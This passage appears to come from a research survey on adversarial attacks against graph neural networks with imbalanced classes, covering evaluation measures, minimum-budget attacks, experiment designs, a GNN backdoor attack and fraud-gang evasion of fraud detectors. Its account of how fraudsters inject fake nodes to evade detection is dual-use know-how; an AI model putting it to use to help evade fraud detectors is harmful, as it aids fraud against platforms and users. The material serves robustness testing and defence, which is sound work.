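Tuning the victim model also affects the results. Choosing its settings on a validation set, instead of fixing them in advance, changed the benchmark's misclassification rates by −16 to +19 points, with an average change of 5 points, ignoring sign. A tester who tunes for plain accuracy may select a model that neglects the rare class. Tuning for balanced accuracy avoids this, and the test report should state which measure the tester used.

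### Measuring the damage

Suppose an attack on the model above leaves the majority untouched, with 931 of 950 nodes still correct, but reduces the correct minority nodes from 30 of 50 to 6. The usual measures give very different impressions of this attack:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.0% | 55.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 79.3 | 56.4 |
| Accuracy on the majority | 98.0% | 98.0% |
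| Accuracy on the minority | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| Precision of minority predictions | 61.2% | 24.0% |
| Attack success rate, all nodes | | 2.5% |
| Attack success rate, majority | | 0% |
| Attack success rate, minority | | 80% |

Accuracy falls by 2.4 points, so many readers would consider the attack weak. Misclassifying 24 majority nodes instead would lower accuracy by the same amount, but would lower balanced accuracy only from 79.0% to 77.7%.

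Balanced accuracy is much better here, but it becomes less sensitive as the number of classes grows. If an attack drives one of Cora's seven classes from 80% accuracy to zero, balanced accuracy falls by 11 points. In a dataset with 40 classes, the same attack result would lower it by two points. A tester therefore needs the accuracy of each class before and after the attack, and can use balanced accuracy as the summary.

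The attack also lowered precision for the minority class, as the precision row shows. It did not change any prediction for a majority node, but the 19 majority nodes that the model mistakes for minority ones now make up most of its minority predictions. In a bot detector, this would mean that most flagged accounts are false alarms. Fraud detectors often rank accounts instead of sorting them into classes, so their tests need ranking measures as well.

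The 80% success rate also needs an error range because it is based on only 30 nodes. If those nodes are a sample from a larger class, the 95% confidence interval is 63% to 90%.

For untargeted attacks, it helps to count both the correct predictions that become wrong and the wrong ones that become correct. If majority-class accuracy is 98.0% before and after an attack, the attack may have changed nothing, or it may have made 15 correct predictions wrong and corrected 15 others. An attack can correct predictions when the attacker works from wrong pseudo-labels.

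The "before" figures must come from the victim model. Zügner and colleagues chose targets that their surrogate classified correctly, but a GCN trained on the clean graph misclassified 10% of them on Cora-ML and 12% on Citeseer. Counting those nodes as successes would attribute errors to the attack that it did not cause. This overcount would probably be largest in a rare class, where models make more errors and their predictions may differ more often.

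Poisoning attacks need one more control because the victim model is retrained after the attack, and retraining alone can change the predictions for nodes close to the decision boundary. The tester can measure this effect by retraining on the clean graph with a new random seed and counting the targets in each class whose predictions change. If 10% of the minority targets and 1% of the majority targets change, retraining alone may explain a nine-point gap in the measured success rates.

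### When few nodes are left to flip

The attack success rate ignores nodes that the model misclassifies before the attack. If the model already misclassifies most of a class, the attack has few nodes left to flip, so a worse model can look more robust.

Compare the model above with one that is more biased towards the majority:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minority nodes correct before | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
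| Flipped by the attack | 24 | 2 |
| Attack success rate, minority | 80% | 40% |
| Minority nodes correct after | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

Model B recognises only half as many minority nodes under attack, even though it is twice as robust by attack success rate. It classified only five minority nodes correctly before the attack, and those were probably the easiest in the class, with large margins and neighbours mostly from their own class. The 40% success rate is also very uncertain, since two flips out of five are compatible with true rates between 12% and 77%.

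In the extreme case, a model assigns every node to the majority class. Gosch and colleagues point out that such a constant classifier has no adversarial examples on any graph. On this test set, it has an accuracy of 95%, an attack success rate of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The attack's success rate can also make an improved model look worse. Suppose a change in training lets model A classify 10 more minority nodes correctly, but the attack flips all 10. The success rate rises from 80% to 85%, although the model is more accurate on the clean graph and as accurate as before under attack.

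Two measures avoid this confusion. The first is accuracy under attack over the whole class, where nodes misclassified on the clean graph count as errors. If the attack cannot correct a misclassified node, this accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The second is the attack success rate on the nodes that both models classify correctly on the clean graph, so the models are compared on the same nodes. If the two models share only a few correct minority nodes, the tester can report that there are too few for a comparison.

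### The fewest edges per node

All of these figures depend on the budget. In the averaging model with a shifted boundary, a minority node with 10 neighbours took 4 added edges to misclassify, and a majority node took 11. The attack therefore fails on both classes with a budget of 3 and succeeds on both with a budget of 11. With any budget from 4 to 10, it succeeds only on the minority class, so the measured success rates are 100% and 0%.

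Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, make a similar objection to fixed budgets: a small one finds no successful attack on some nodes, and a large one wastes changes on others. They instead look for the smallest number of edge changes that misclassifies each node,

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{with} \quad m_v(\delta) < 0$$

where $\delta$ has a 1 for every edge of node $v$ that the attacker adds or removes, $\|\delta\|_0$ counts those changes, and $m_v(\delta)$ is the resulting margin. They define this minimum as the robustness of the node.

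Their algorithm, MiBTack, alternates between two steps. It first uses projected gradient descent to search for the most damaging changes within the current budget, treating each possible edge as a number between 0 and 1. It then lowers the budget if the node is misclassified and raises it otherwise. The search keeps crossing the decision boundary as it converges on the smallest budget that works. Zhang and colleagues mainly consider evasion by an attacker who knows the model's parameters, and they report that the attack succeeded on every target across three GNNs and four graphs.

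The search can miss a better combination of edges, so its result is an upper limit on the true minimum. A tester can check a budget of one edge exactly, because a node in Cora has 2,707 possible edges, existing or not, and changing each in turn takes little compute. If no single change causes the model to misclassify the node, its minimum is at least two. Checking all pairs would take about 3.7 million trials per node.

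The minimum budget is useful for comparing classes because it is zero for a node that the model misclassifies on the clean graph. These nodes can therefore stay in the data. Dropping them could make a class look more robust than it is. The tester can then plot, for each class, the share of nodes misclassified with at most k changes, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each curve starts at the class's clean error rate, and every fixed-budget result is a point on it.

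A single summary number is harder to choose. If more than half of a class is misclassified before the attack, its median is zero whatever the attack does, so the clean error rate and the median of the remaining nodes should be reported separately. If the tester stops the search at some maximum, say 20 edges, the median is safer than the mean, because the mean depends on the value assigned to the unbroken nodes.

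A target's degree still affects how easy it is to attack. Four changes can remove every neighbour of a node that has four, but they hardly affect the neighbourhood of a node with 100. In the averaging model, the number of added edges needed is proportional to degree, so dividing the minimum number of changes by the degree removes most of this effect. Real GNNs will follow that rule only roughly. The undivided number is also worth reporting because it is closer to the effort an attack requires.

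### When edge changes alter the true class

Gosch and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all of these counts. An adversarial example is supposed to change the prediction without changing the correct answer. People can check this by looking at an image, but not easily for a graph. If an attacker removes all of a paper's citations and adds citations to another field, the graph may no longer support the original label, in which case it is reasonable for the model's prediction to change.

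Their definition makes this precise with a reference classifier $g$, which stands in for the correct answer. A changed graph is adversarial for a model $f$ at node $v$ if three conditions hold:

- $f$ and $g$ agree on $v$ in the original graph.
- $g$ gives the same answer for $v$ in the changed graph.
- $f$ gives a different answer.

Over-robustness is the reverse case, in which $g$'s prediction changes and $f$'s does not. Gosch and colleagues used the best possible classifier as $g$ on their synthetic graphs and found that common budgets allow many changes that alter the most likely class.

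Nodes with few neighbours are the most affected. In the synthetic graphs, which imitate Cora, the average node has about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, so deleting four edges is enough to isolate it. Nettack's check on the degree distribution does not prevent such changes. Gosch and colleagues note that someone could rewire an entire graph by swapping the ends of edges without changing the degree distribution.

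The severity of the problem depends on how informative the node features are. Using the edges raised the best possible classifier's accuracy from 50.8% to 89.7% when the features were almost uninformative, but only from 99.3% to 99.8% when they were very informative. In the second case, a few edge changes will rarely alter the most likely class.

Their two classes were equally common. With a rare class, the objection should carry more weight for minority nodes than for majority nodes, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that 5% of nodes belong to the minority, that minority nodes have a homophily of 0.6, that degrees are distributed alike in both classes, and that the features carry no information. If neighbours are independent of one another given the node's class, a node's chance of belonging to the minority is:

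| Neighbours of the node | Chance of minority |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One majority | 2% |
| One minority | 60% |
| One minority, one majority | 38% |
| Two minority, two majority | 88% |
| Three minority, two majority | 99.5% |

If a minority node's only neighbour is also in the minority, the node has a 60% chance of belonging to the minority, given its edges. Deleting the edge between them lowers that chance to 5%, and adding a majority neighbour lowers it to 38%, so either change makes the majority the better guess. No single change alters the most likely class of a majority node with one majority neighbour, which still has a 62% chance of being in the majority after a minority neighbour is added. A minority node with five neighbours, three of them from its own class, also keeps its most likely class after any single change.

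When changing one edge makes a model misclassify a minority-class node that has one neighbour, the best possible classifier might make the same prediction. Attacks on these nodes also have the highest success rates in the benchmark, 88% on Cora.

The objection does not make the error harmless. A bot that has befriended genuine users is still a bot, and a detector that now passes it has failed. But the objection does affect how to explain the error. If the edges still support the right answer, the model is at fault. Otherwise, a better model working from the same data might not help, and the detector's owner may need other evidence about the account.

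A tester can partly separate these cases. On a synthetic graph with unequal classes, the tester can calculate the best possible classifier and use it as the reference. On a real graph, the tester can train a classifier that ignores edges. If it correctly classifies a node that the attacked GNN gets wrong, the features alone were enough for the right answer, and the GNN gave too much weight to the altered edges. If it also gets the node wrong, the test is inconclusive. The tester should also report separate results for nodes with one or two neighbours rather than exclude them, because in some graphs they may make up most of the rare class.

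## Varying the imbalance while holding everything else fixed

Per-class results can show that a rare class is fragile, but not that its rarity is the reason. To test that, a researcher has to change the imbalance ratio, keep everything else the same and repeat the attack. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for structural attacks, so the design proposed here borrows from studies that varied imbalance for other purposes.

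Comparing attack results on existing graphs with different ratios doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, because the graphs also differ in many other ways. *When Noisy Labels Meet Class Imbalance on Graphs* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists ratios that, converted to the definition used here, are about 1.9 for Pubmed, 2.8 for Citeseer and 4.5 for Cora. But in the Nettack experiments of *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020), 50% of the targets on Citeseer had only one neighbour, compared with 21.5% on Cora. Nodes with one neighbour are the easiest to attack, so Citeseer could look more fragile than Cora despite its lower ratio.

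### Thinning the labels on a fixed graph

The simplest version of the experiment keeps the graph fixed and changes only which nodes have training labels. In an evasion attack, every test node then has the same features, neighbours and possible edge changes at every imbalance ratio, so any change in a given attack's success must come from the trained weights of the victim model or the attacker's surrogate.

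The usual recipe of thinning three classes from 20 labels each, which Xia and colleagues follow, cuts the total on Cora from 140 labels at a ratio of 1 to 86 at a ratio of 10, so the tester cannot separate the effect of imbalance from that of having fewer labels. (On Pubmed, which has only three classes, the recipe taken literally would thin all of them and create no imbalance.) The tester can avoid this by giving the removed labels to the other classes:

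| Labels in each of 3 rare classes | Labels in each of the other 4 | Ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 140 |
| 12 | 26 | 2.2 | 140 |
| 8 | 29 | 3.6 | 140 |
| 4 | 32 | 8 | 140 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 28 |

The bottom row, where every class has 4 labels, is a control. With a fixed total, a higher ratio always leaves the rare classes with fewer labels, and a class with 4 labels may be easy to attack however many the other classes have. If its nodes are as easy to attack when every class has 4 labels as when the majority classes have 32, the cause is the shortage of labels. If they are easier to attack when the majority classes have 32, the extra majority labels are making them more vulnerable, as expected if the majority dominates training.

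The procedure is:

1. Set aside the validation and test nodes once, and never take training labels from them.
2. For each repetition, put the remaining nodes of each class in random order. At every ratio, take the labels from the top of these lists, so that the training sets overlap as much as possible.
3. Train the victim model with the same settings at every ratio and record each class's clean accuracy.
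4. Attack the same test nodes with the same method and budget.
5. Repeat with new random orders, and change which classes are rare.
6. Plot the success rate in each class against the ratio.

Changing which classes are rare matters because some classes are harder to classify than others. The tester can then compare the same class with 4 labels and with 32, rather than comparing two different classes.

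### The levels in IGL-Bench

Qin and colleagues offer a ready-made version of label thinning in their benchmark, IGL-Bench. They use 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and the rest for testing, and set the ratio to 1, 20 or 100. The number of labels is meant to shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. On Cora, the total is 273 at both of the imbalanced levels:

| Ratio | Labels per class on Cora |
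|---|---|
| 20 | 100, 80, 40, 24, 15, 9, 5 |
| 100 | 200, 31, 17, 14, 6, 3, 2 |

The same total spread evenly would give each class 39 labels. The fixed total makes these levels a better starting point than the 20-label recipe, but they need two changes for an attack test. The first is a fixed test set, because the current one consists of whatever nodes are left over and its mix of classes shifts with the ratio. The second is to add levels between 1 and 20, which would show more about where any effect begins. The current levels are far apart, and between ratios of 20 and 100 the smallest class loses only three labels while the largest gains 100 and ends up with 73% of the total.

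The ratio alone also doesn't show how scarce the labels are. At a ratio of 100, the smallest class has 2 labels on Cora but 17 on Pubmed, so a tester should publish the label counts as well as the ratio.

When Qin and colleagues call a method "robust", they mean that its accuracy falls little as the imbalance ratio rises. They found resampling methods more robust in this sense than reweighting and data augmentation, but their tests involved no attacker, so the result is not evidence about how those methods cope with edge changes.

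Another of their experiments, useful as a control, gave every class the same number of labels and varied the degrees of the labelled nodes. They did this by drawing many random training sets and keeping those with the desired mix of degrees. On Cora, the best-connected labelled nodes had on average 2.0 times as many neighbours as the rest at the lowest level of degree imbalance and 6.7 times as many at the highest. Running the same attack on these training sets would show how much the degree of labelled nodes matters when the classes are balanced. A tester could also use this selection method to vary the class imbalance while keeping the degrees and homophily of the labelled nodes similar.

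### Generating graphs with set class sizes

Thinning labels cannot show what happens when a class has few nodes in the graph. For this, the tester can generate graphs from a stochastic block model. Simply making one class smaller is a mistake, because it also changes degree and homophily. The table shows the averages for four such graphs:

| Graph | Class sizes | Minority degree | Minority homophily | Majority degree | Majority homophily |
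|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 550, 550 | 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Same edge probabilities | 1,000, 100 | 5.1 | 0.29 | 14.9 | 0.98 |
| Adjusted probabilities | 1,000, 100 | 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.98 |
| Three classes | 500, 500, 50 | 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.80 |

If the imbalance increases while the edge probabilities stay the same, minority nodes lose half their neighbours, and most of the rest belong to the other class. An attack would probably succeed more often against these nodes, but the tester could not tell whether the cause was class size, degree or homophily.

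Adjusting the probabilities fixes this only for the minority. The 100 minority nodes have two cross-class edges each, so the 1,000 majority nodes average only 0.2 each. In a two-class graph, changing the class ratio therefore always changes degree or homophily in at least one class.

With a third class, the imbalance can vary while average degree and homophily stay fixed, because the two large classes can link mostly to each other, which gives their nodes enough neighbours from other classes. For example, a graph with classes of 500, 500 and 50 nodes has an imbalance ratio of 10 but can have the same average degree and homophily as a graph with three classes of 350. This works as long as the largest class does not need more cross-class edges than the other classes together can supply. The attacker still has more nodes of other classes to connect a minority node to, 1,000 instead of 700. If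 that might matter, the tester can limit the attacker to a random 700 of them.

Giving every class the same number of labels isolates the effect of class size in the graph. A further run with both label counts and class sizes imbalanced shows whether the two effects add up.

The node features should also resemble real ones. *Dagger* generates graphs for one of its baselines with a block model and takes the features from randomly chosen nodes of a real graph. This keeps the overall mix of features realistic but removes the connection between a node's features and its class. For an attack test, it would be better to draw the features of each generated class from a single real class.

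Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GAD in the Wild*, changed class sizes on real graphs without changing any edges. Their benchmark tests how well models detect anomalies, such as accounts that spread misinformation, and includes no adversarial attacks. To make anomalies rarer, they relabelled most of them as normal and replaced their features with the average features of their normal neighbours. This reduced the share of anomalies in a Twitter graph from 6.66% to 0.5% and 0.1%, raising the ratio of normal nodes to anomalies from about 14 to 199 and 999.

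They write that only the anomaly ratio changes, but the relabelling must also lower the homophily of the remaining anomalies. Suppose one of these had five anomalous and five normal neighbours. If the tester keeps the labels of a random 1 in 67 anomalies, nearly all of its anomalous neighbours become normal, and its expected homophily falls from 0.5 to less than 0.01. This method is therefore unsuitable for isolating the effect of the ratio, unless the original anomalies had few links to each other.

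Zhou and colleagues also used enlarged copies of the original graphs, and checked that degrees and features still matched by requiring no significant difference on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The check is worth copying, but it is weak for small classes. With 50 minority nodes in one graph and 350 in the other, the share of nodes below some degree could differ by about 20 percentage points without producing a significant result. Reporting the size of the difference is more informative.

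### Confounds and how to recognise them

Even a careful design can let something other than the ratio change. Most of these confounds leave a recognisable pattern in the results:

| What else changes | How it would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of labels | Success rises in every class, including those that lost no labels | Keep the total fixed |
| Number of labels in the rare class | The control with few labels everywhere gives the same success rate | Report the control alongside |
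| Test nodes | The targets' average degree or homophily drifts with the ratio | Use one fixed test set |
| Homophily or degree in generated graphs | Success changes as much when only homophily or degree varies | Adjust the edge probabilities |
| Position of the labels | Results vary more between draws than between ratios | Use more draws |
| Quality of the attacker's surrogate | Success falls for a grey-box attack but not for a white-box one | Run both |
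| Clean accuracy | The success rate falls while fewer nodes survive the attack | Count the edges needed per node, with zero for existing errors |

A grey-box attacker trains a surrogate model on the same imbalanced labels as the victim, so a higher imbalance ratio can weaken both models. The success rate might then stay flat because the weaker attack offsets the victim's greater fragility. An attack that uses the victim's own weights and the true labels avoids this problem.

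Recording which edges the attacker changes also helps. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares the homophily of targets before and after an attack and groups their new neighbours by whether they belong to the target's own class, its second most likely class or any other class. In *Graph Information Bottleneck*, at least 98.5% of the edges that Nettack added joined nodes of different classes. If this share fell as the imbalance ratio rose, the surrogate model would probably be misclassifying minority nodes as majority ones.

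The tester also needs results without an attack at every ratio, because imbalance lowers accuracy even with perfect labels and no attack. In a study of random label errors, Xia and colleagues kept 30% of the labels wrong and varied the ratio from about 1.1 to 10, then fixed the ratio at about 1.4 and varied the share of wrong labels from 10% to 50%. Accuracy fell in both series, but we cannot tell from these results whether wrong labels do more damage when classes are imbalanced. Similarly, a fall in accuracy under attack as the ratio rises is no evidence that the attack has become stronger. The tester has to subtract the fall on the clean graph.

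A few repetitions may not be enough. In one of Ngo and colleagues' tests of feature-attack variants, the average misclassification rate on Pubmed was 36%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With that much variation, reliably distinguishing two imbalance ratios whose true success rates differ by 10 points takes about 100 independent repetitions at each ratio. Using the same test nodes and overlapping training sets at both ratios reduces this number. If the results at the two ratios have a correlation of 0.8, about 20 repetitions are enough. Many attacks vary much less, so a short pilot run is the best way to estimate how many repetitions are needed.

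### A backdoor attack on a class with fewer labels

The nearest controlled measurement for GNNs concerns a backdoor attack called BA-Logic. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, March 2026) describes how the attack attaches small groups of fake nodes, called triggers, to labelled training nodes of a target class. The labels stay correct, but the trained model learns to associate the trigger with the class. The attacker can then make the model assign another node to that class by attaching a trigger to it. In the main experiments, this worked on 98.5% of the targets for a GCN on Cora.

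To test the effect of imbalance, Zhang, Ma and Dai removed a growing share of the target class's labels and left the other classes unchanged. For comparison, they also removed labels from all classes. The attack weakened in both cases, more so when only the target class lost labels, but its success rate remained high.

The comparison works much like the control in which every class has few labels. If both procedures remove the same share, the target class keeps about the same number of labelled nodes under both, so the attacker has about as many nodes to poison. The main difference is whether the other classes keep their labels. The attack's success falls more when they do, which suggests that imbalance itself hinders this attack, beyond the shortage of labels. The paper only plots these results, so the size of the difference is hard to judge.

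The same comparison can be made for edge attacks, but the direction of the result does not carry over. BA-Logic pushes nodes into the class with few labels, while an attacker hiding bots pushes them out of it. A model biased against predicting a rare class should make the first task harder and the second easier. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that rare-class nodes need fewer edge changes, but does not test it. The BA-Logic attacker also adds nodes and designs their features, whereas a structural attacker has to use existing nodes.

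Zhang, Ma and Dai also generated versions of their graphs with different levels of homophily. The attack's success rate stayed high throughout, although clean accuracy changed considerably. Edge attacks may well be more sensitive, because they rely on existing nodes of other classes to change the prediction.

### Four balance levels in a model-stealing attack

*Dagger*, from September 2026, varies the class balance of the attacker's queries instead of the victim's training labels. The attacker asks the victim model to classify 5% of the nodes in the graph, 135 on Cora, and trains a copy on the answers. The paper keeps the total number of queries fixed and divides them among the classes in four ways: in proportion to the number of training nodes that the victim assigns to each class, to the square root of that number, to its cube root, or equally. If the victim assigned 45 times as many nodes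 to the largest class as to the smallest, the highest ratio reported for Cora, the largest class would get about 45, 6.7, 3.6 or 1 times as many queries as the smallest.

Other things changed along with the balance, which may partly explain why more balance did not steadily improve the copy. When the victim was a GCN, the accuracy of its answers rose and then fell as the queries became more balanced, while the share of queried nodes without any queried neighbour fell and then rose. These quantities changed differently for other victims. Some of the irregularity could also be noise, since the results are averages of three trials and the Cora test set has only about 270 nodes.

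The roots would be useful in an edge-attack experiment because they provide intermediate levels with a fixed total. Tracking degree and isolated nodes at each level would also be useful, because it shows what else has changed. The results do not carry over, because the victim's training labels are the same at all four levels, the attacker changes no edges, and success means that the copy agrees with the victim, not that the victim makes an error. The results would matter more for a structural attacker who has no training labels and has to build a surrogate from the victim's answers. For that attacker, the experiment suggests that spreading queries evenly over the classes is not always best.

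## Attacks on detectors where fraud is the rare class

Fraud detection data is naturally imbalanced because fraudulent reviews, accounts and payments are rare. The people with a motive to attack the detector belong to the minority class. Researchers have attacked such detectors with fake nodes, altered features and rerouted payments, and measured how much fraud went undetected, but none of them varied how rare the fraud was.

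### Fraud shares and neighbours in the common datasets

Much of this research uses the same four public graphs. YelpChi links reviews of hotels and restaurants, Amazon links users who reviewed musical instruments, T-Finance links accounts through transactions, and Elliptic links Bitcoin transactions through payment flows. The fraud shares below come from *PREF-Gate* (2026) and, for Elliptic, from *Graph Anomaly Detection as Finite-Horizon Control* (2026). The homophily figures come from *Towards Anomaly-Aware Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning for Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025).

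| Dataset | Fraud share | Imbalance ratio | Homophily of fraud nodes | Homophily of benign nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 14.5% | 5.9 | 0.195 | 0.867 |
| Amazon | 6.9% | 13.5 | 0.102 | 0.968 |
| T-Finance | 4.6% | 20.8 | 0.543 | 0.976 |
| Elliptic | 9.8% | 9.2 | 0.234 | 0.985 |

Papers give different figures for two of these shares. *Mitigating Message Imbalance in Fraud Detection with Dual-View Graph Representation Learning* (2025) gives 9.5% for Amazon. The graph has 821 fraudulent users among 11,944, or 6.9%, so the 9.5% figure probably excludes about 3,300 unlabelled users. On Elliptic, illicit transactions make up 9.8% of the 46,564 labelled transactions but only about 2.2% of all 203,769. Counting the unlabelled transactions as benign would raise the ratio of benign to illicit transactions from 9 to about 44.

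Rarity alone produces much of the low homophily that makes fraud nodes look camouflaged. If edges were independent of the labels, a fraud node's homophily on YelpChi would be roughly the fraud share of 0.145, only slightly below the actual 0.195. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (2024) reports a homophily score that corrects for class sizes and is near zero when edges are independent of the labels. The score is 0.05 on YelpChi and Amazon but 0.44 on T-Finance, where fraudulent accounts clearly tend to link to each other.

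Even without an attack, fraud nodes with few fraudulent neighbours can be much harder to find. *Towards Anomaly-Aware Pre-Training* splits the fraud nodes into quarters by homophily and reports the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), a measure of how well a detector ranks fraud above everything else. For BWGNN, a GNN built for this task, PR-AUC was 87 points lower in the bottom quarter than in the top quarter on T-Finance, and 57 points lower on Amazon. There was no difference on YelpChi, but BWGNN's PR-AUC there was only 23.7, compared with 14.5 for random guessing.

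The labels and splits also have problems. YelpChi's labels come from Yelp's own review filter, which *DGraph* (2022) describes as about 90% accurate, so an attack counted as successful on this graph may sometimes change a wrong prediction to a correct one. *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin* (2019) trained on Elliptic's first 34 time steps and tested on the last 15. According to *Who Sent It or How It Moved?* (2026), later work found that information leaks between training and test data, partly because the same Bitcoin addresses recur in both. A model could therefore look robust to edge changes only because it has learned to recognise addresses.

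### Missed fraud and false alarms

An attacker wants the detector to classify fraud nodes as benign, so the attack objective usually covers only fraud nodes, like the single-class objectives described earlier. A detector can also flag benign nodes as fraud, which wastes investigators' time and can block honest customers, but an ordinary fraudster gains little from this error.

When most nodes are benign, a fraudster has many benign neighbours to hide among. On YelpChi, two reviews share an edge if they have the same author, cover the same product in the same month, or give the same product the same star rating. Posting one fake review of a popular restaurant therefore creates edges to many benign reviews. The average review has about 167 neighbours, so an attack budget that counts single edges misjudges the effort an attack takes.

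*When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, 2026) therefore rates each kind of edge by how hard it is for a fraudster to create. Reviewing a popular product is very easy, while reusing an old account is hard. In the paper's tests, fraud nodes added edges or cut ties to accomplices at test time. Graph detectors trained on clean data then did worse than the same kind of model without edges in 58 of 90 settings. Nodes with no neighbours of a given kind are the most vulnerable, because a single new edge then determines the entire neighbourhood average. On YelpChi, 82% of fraudulent reviews are the only review by their author.

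### Fraud groups that inject fake nodes

Earlier studies, such as *BinarizedAttack* (2021) and *From Bi-Level to One-Level* (2022), had poisoned edges to help chosen nodes evade anomaly detectors. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, turned to GNNs designed for fraud detection and to fraudsters who work together. They built three cases:

| Case | Nodes | Fraud nodes | Ratio | How they grouped fraud nodes |
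|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news (GossipCop-S) | 16,488 articles | 3,898 | 3.2 | Same user tweeted them |
| Spam reviews (YelpChi) | 45,900 reviews | 6,656 | 5.9 | Same author, or same product and month |
| Insurance fraud (LifeIns) | 122,792 claims | 1,264 | 96 | Insurer's experts grouped them |

Each group tries to get all its fraud nodes classified as benign by adding fake nodes, such as new reviews, without changing existing edges. This is an evasion attack in which the attacker knows the graph and some labels but has to plan on a surrogate model. The attack budget grows with the group's neighbourhood, up to a cap. Budgets are large relative to the groups. On the fake-news graph, the average attack adds 52 nodes and 2,356 edges, while the average test group has fewer than 12 articles.

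The attack MonTi designs all its fake nodes together. It first picks up to 128 useful nodes near the target nodes. A transformer, a network that weighs every item in a set against every other, then processes the targets, these nearby nodes and the fake nodes at once, and outputs the features and edges of every fake node. Older methods mostly add fake nodes one at a time and give each the same number of edges. MonTi can give them different numbers of edges and link them to each other.

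Choi and colleagues compared MonTi with four other injection attacks (G-NIA, TDGIA, Cluster Attack and G²A2C). They tested the attacks on three general GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and three fraud detectors (CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA). CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select neighbours by similarity, and GAGA combines neighbours in groups based on their known labels. Each table cell gives three percentages of target nodes misclassified, first with no attack, then under the strongest older attack, then under MonTi.

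| Victim | Surrogate | Fake news | Spam reviews | Insurance fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | GCN | 46.7 / 75.1 / 92.6 | 87.1 / 90.9 / 92.2 | 27.7 / 83.3 / 99.5 |
| GraphSAGE | GraphSAGE | 26.0 / 67.7 / 97.1 | 43.8 / 64.6 / 65.3 | 13.7 / 37.8 / 61.0 |
| GAT | GAT | 11.3 / 63.2 / 94.3 | 35.1 / 55.5 / 93.3 | 16.8 / 96.6 / 100 |
| CARE-GNN | CARE-GNN | 48.0 / 60.0 / 90.2 | 29.8 / 32.5 / 31.9 | 16.4 / 18.1 / 26.8 |
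| PC-GNN | PC-GNN | 55.6 / 62.6 / 90.1 | 59.1 / 63.2 / 69.9 | 16.2 / 20.1 / 20.6 |
| GAGA | GAGA | 21.7 / 25.7 / 46.9 | 28.0 / 31.1 / 37.7 | 15.7 / 17.4 / 35.0 |
| CARE-GNN | GCN | 48.0 / 60.7 / 88.4 | 29.8 / 34.8 / 55.6 | 16.4 / 18.3 / 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | GCN | 55.6 / 66.3 / 89.4 | 59.1 / 63.6 / 94.2 | 16.2 / 20.1 / 19.8 |
| GAGA | GCN | 21.7 / 25.8 / 41.3 | 28.0 / 28.8 / 29.6 | 15.7 / 23.4 / 27.3 |

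These rates include fraud that the detector missed before the attack. A GCN on YelpChi already missed 87% of the targets, so the attack could add little. On the fake-news graph, an attack with a GCN as the surrogate reduced the share of targets that CARE-GNN caught from 52% to 12%. The fake-news groups also overlap heavily, so the averages count some nodes repeatedly and give more weight to articles that many users tweeted.

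Attacks did not always work best when the surrogate was the same type of model as the victim. Against CARE-GNN on YelpChi, MonTi achieved 55.6% with a GCN surrogate but only 31.9% with a CARE-GNN surrogate, so testing with only the matching surrogate would have made this detector look almost immune.

On the fake-news graph, CARE-GNN's misclassification rate rose more for larger groups. It rose from 48.0% to 58.7% in the smallest neighbourhoods, which had at most 10 nodes, and from 55.0% to 98.7% in those with over 1,000. But the budget formula gives the small groups one fake node and the large ones at least 50, so the comparison does not show that large groups are easier to hide for the same effort.

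The attack changed the three fraud detectors' misclassification rate among all other test nodes by at most 0.07 percentage points, so an owner who watches only false alarms or overall accuracy would hardly notice it.

### A defence that relearns the graph

*Safeguarding Fraud Detection from Attacks* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, IJCAI 2024) presents a detector called GLSGNN and an attack to test it. The attack poisons features and edges together. It randomly selects up to 25% of the fraud nodes and moves some of their features to between the 40% and 60% quantiles of benign values. In the insurance data, it also replaces the provider on a fraudulent claim with that of a random benign claim, which connects the fraudulent claim to benign neighbours. In the Amazon data, it adds fake edges directly.

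The defence assumes that an attack leaves the graph denser and adds edges between classes. It writes the adjacency matrix as a product of three matrices, $U\Sigma V^\top$, and trains these along with the GNN's weights, so that the model learns a repaired graph $A$ as it learns to classify. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{out} + \alpha\|A\|_F + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(y_i-y_j)^2 + \gamma\|A-A^{(0)}\|_F$$

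where $\mathcal{L}_{out}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and $A^{(0)}$ is the graph as received. The second term favours a sparse graph, the third penalises edges between fraud and benign nodes, and the last keeps the repaired graph close to the original.

The table compares GLSGNN with two ordinary GNNs and RT-GCN, an older robust model. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random fraud node scores higher than a random benign one.

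| Graph | Model | ROC-AUC, no attack | ROC-AUC, 25% attacked | Macro-F1, no attack | Macro-F1, 25% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | GCN | 0.830 | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| Amazon | GAT | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Amazon | RT-GCN | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.911 | 0.902 |
| Amazon | GLSGNN | 0.967 | 0.965 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
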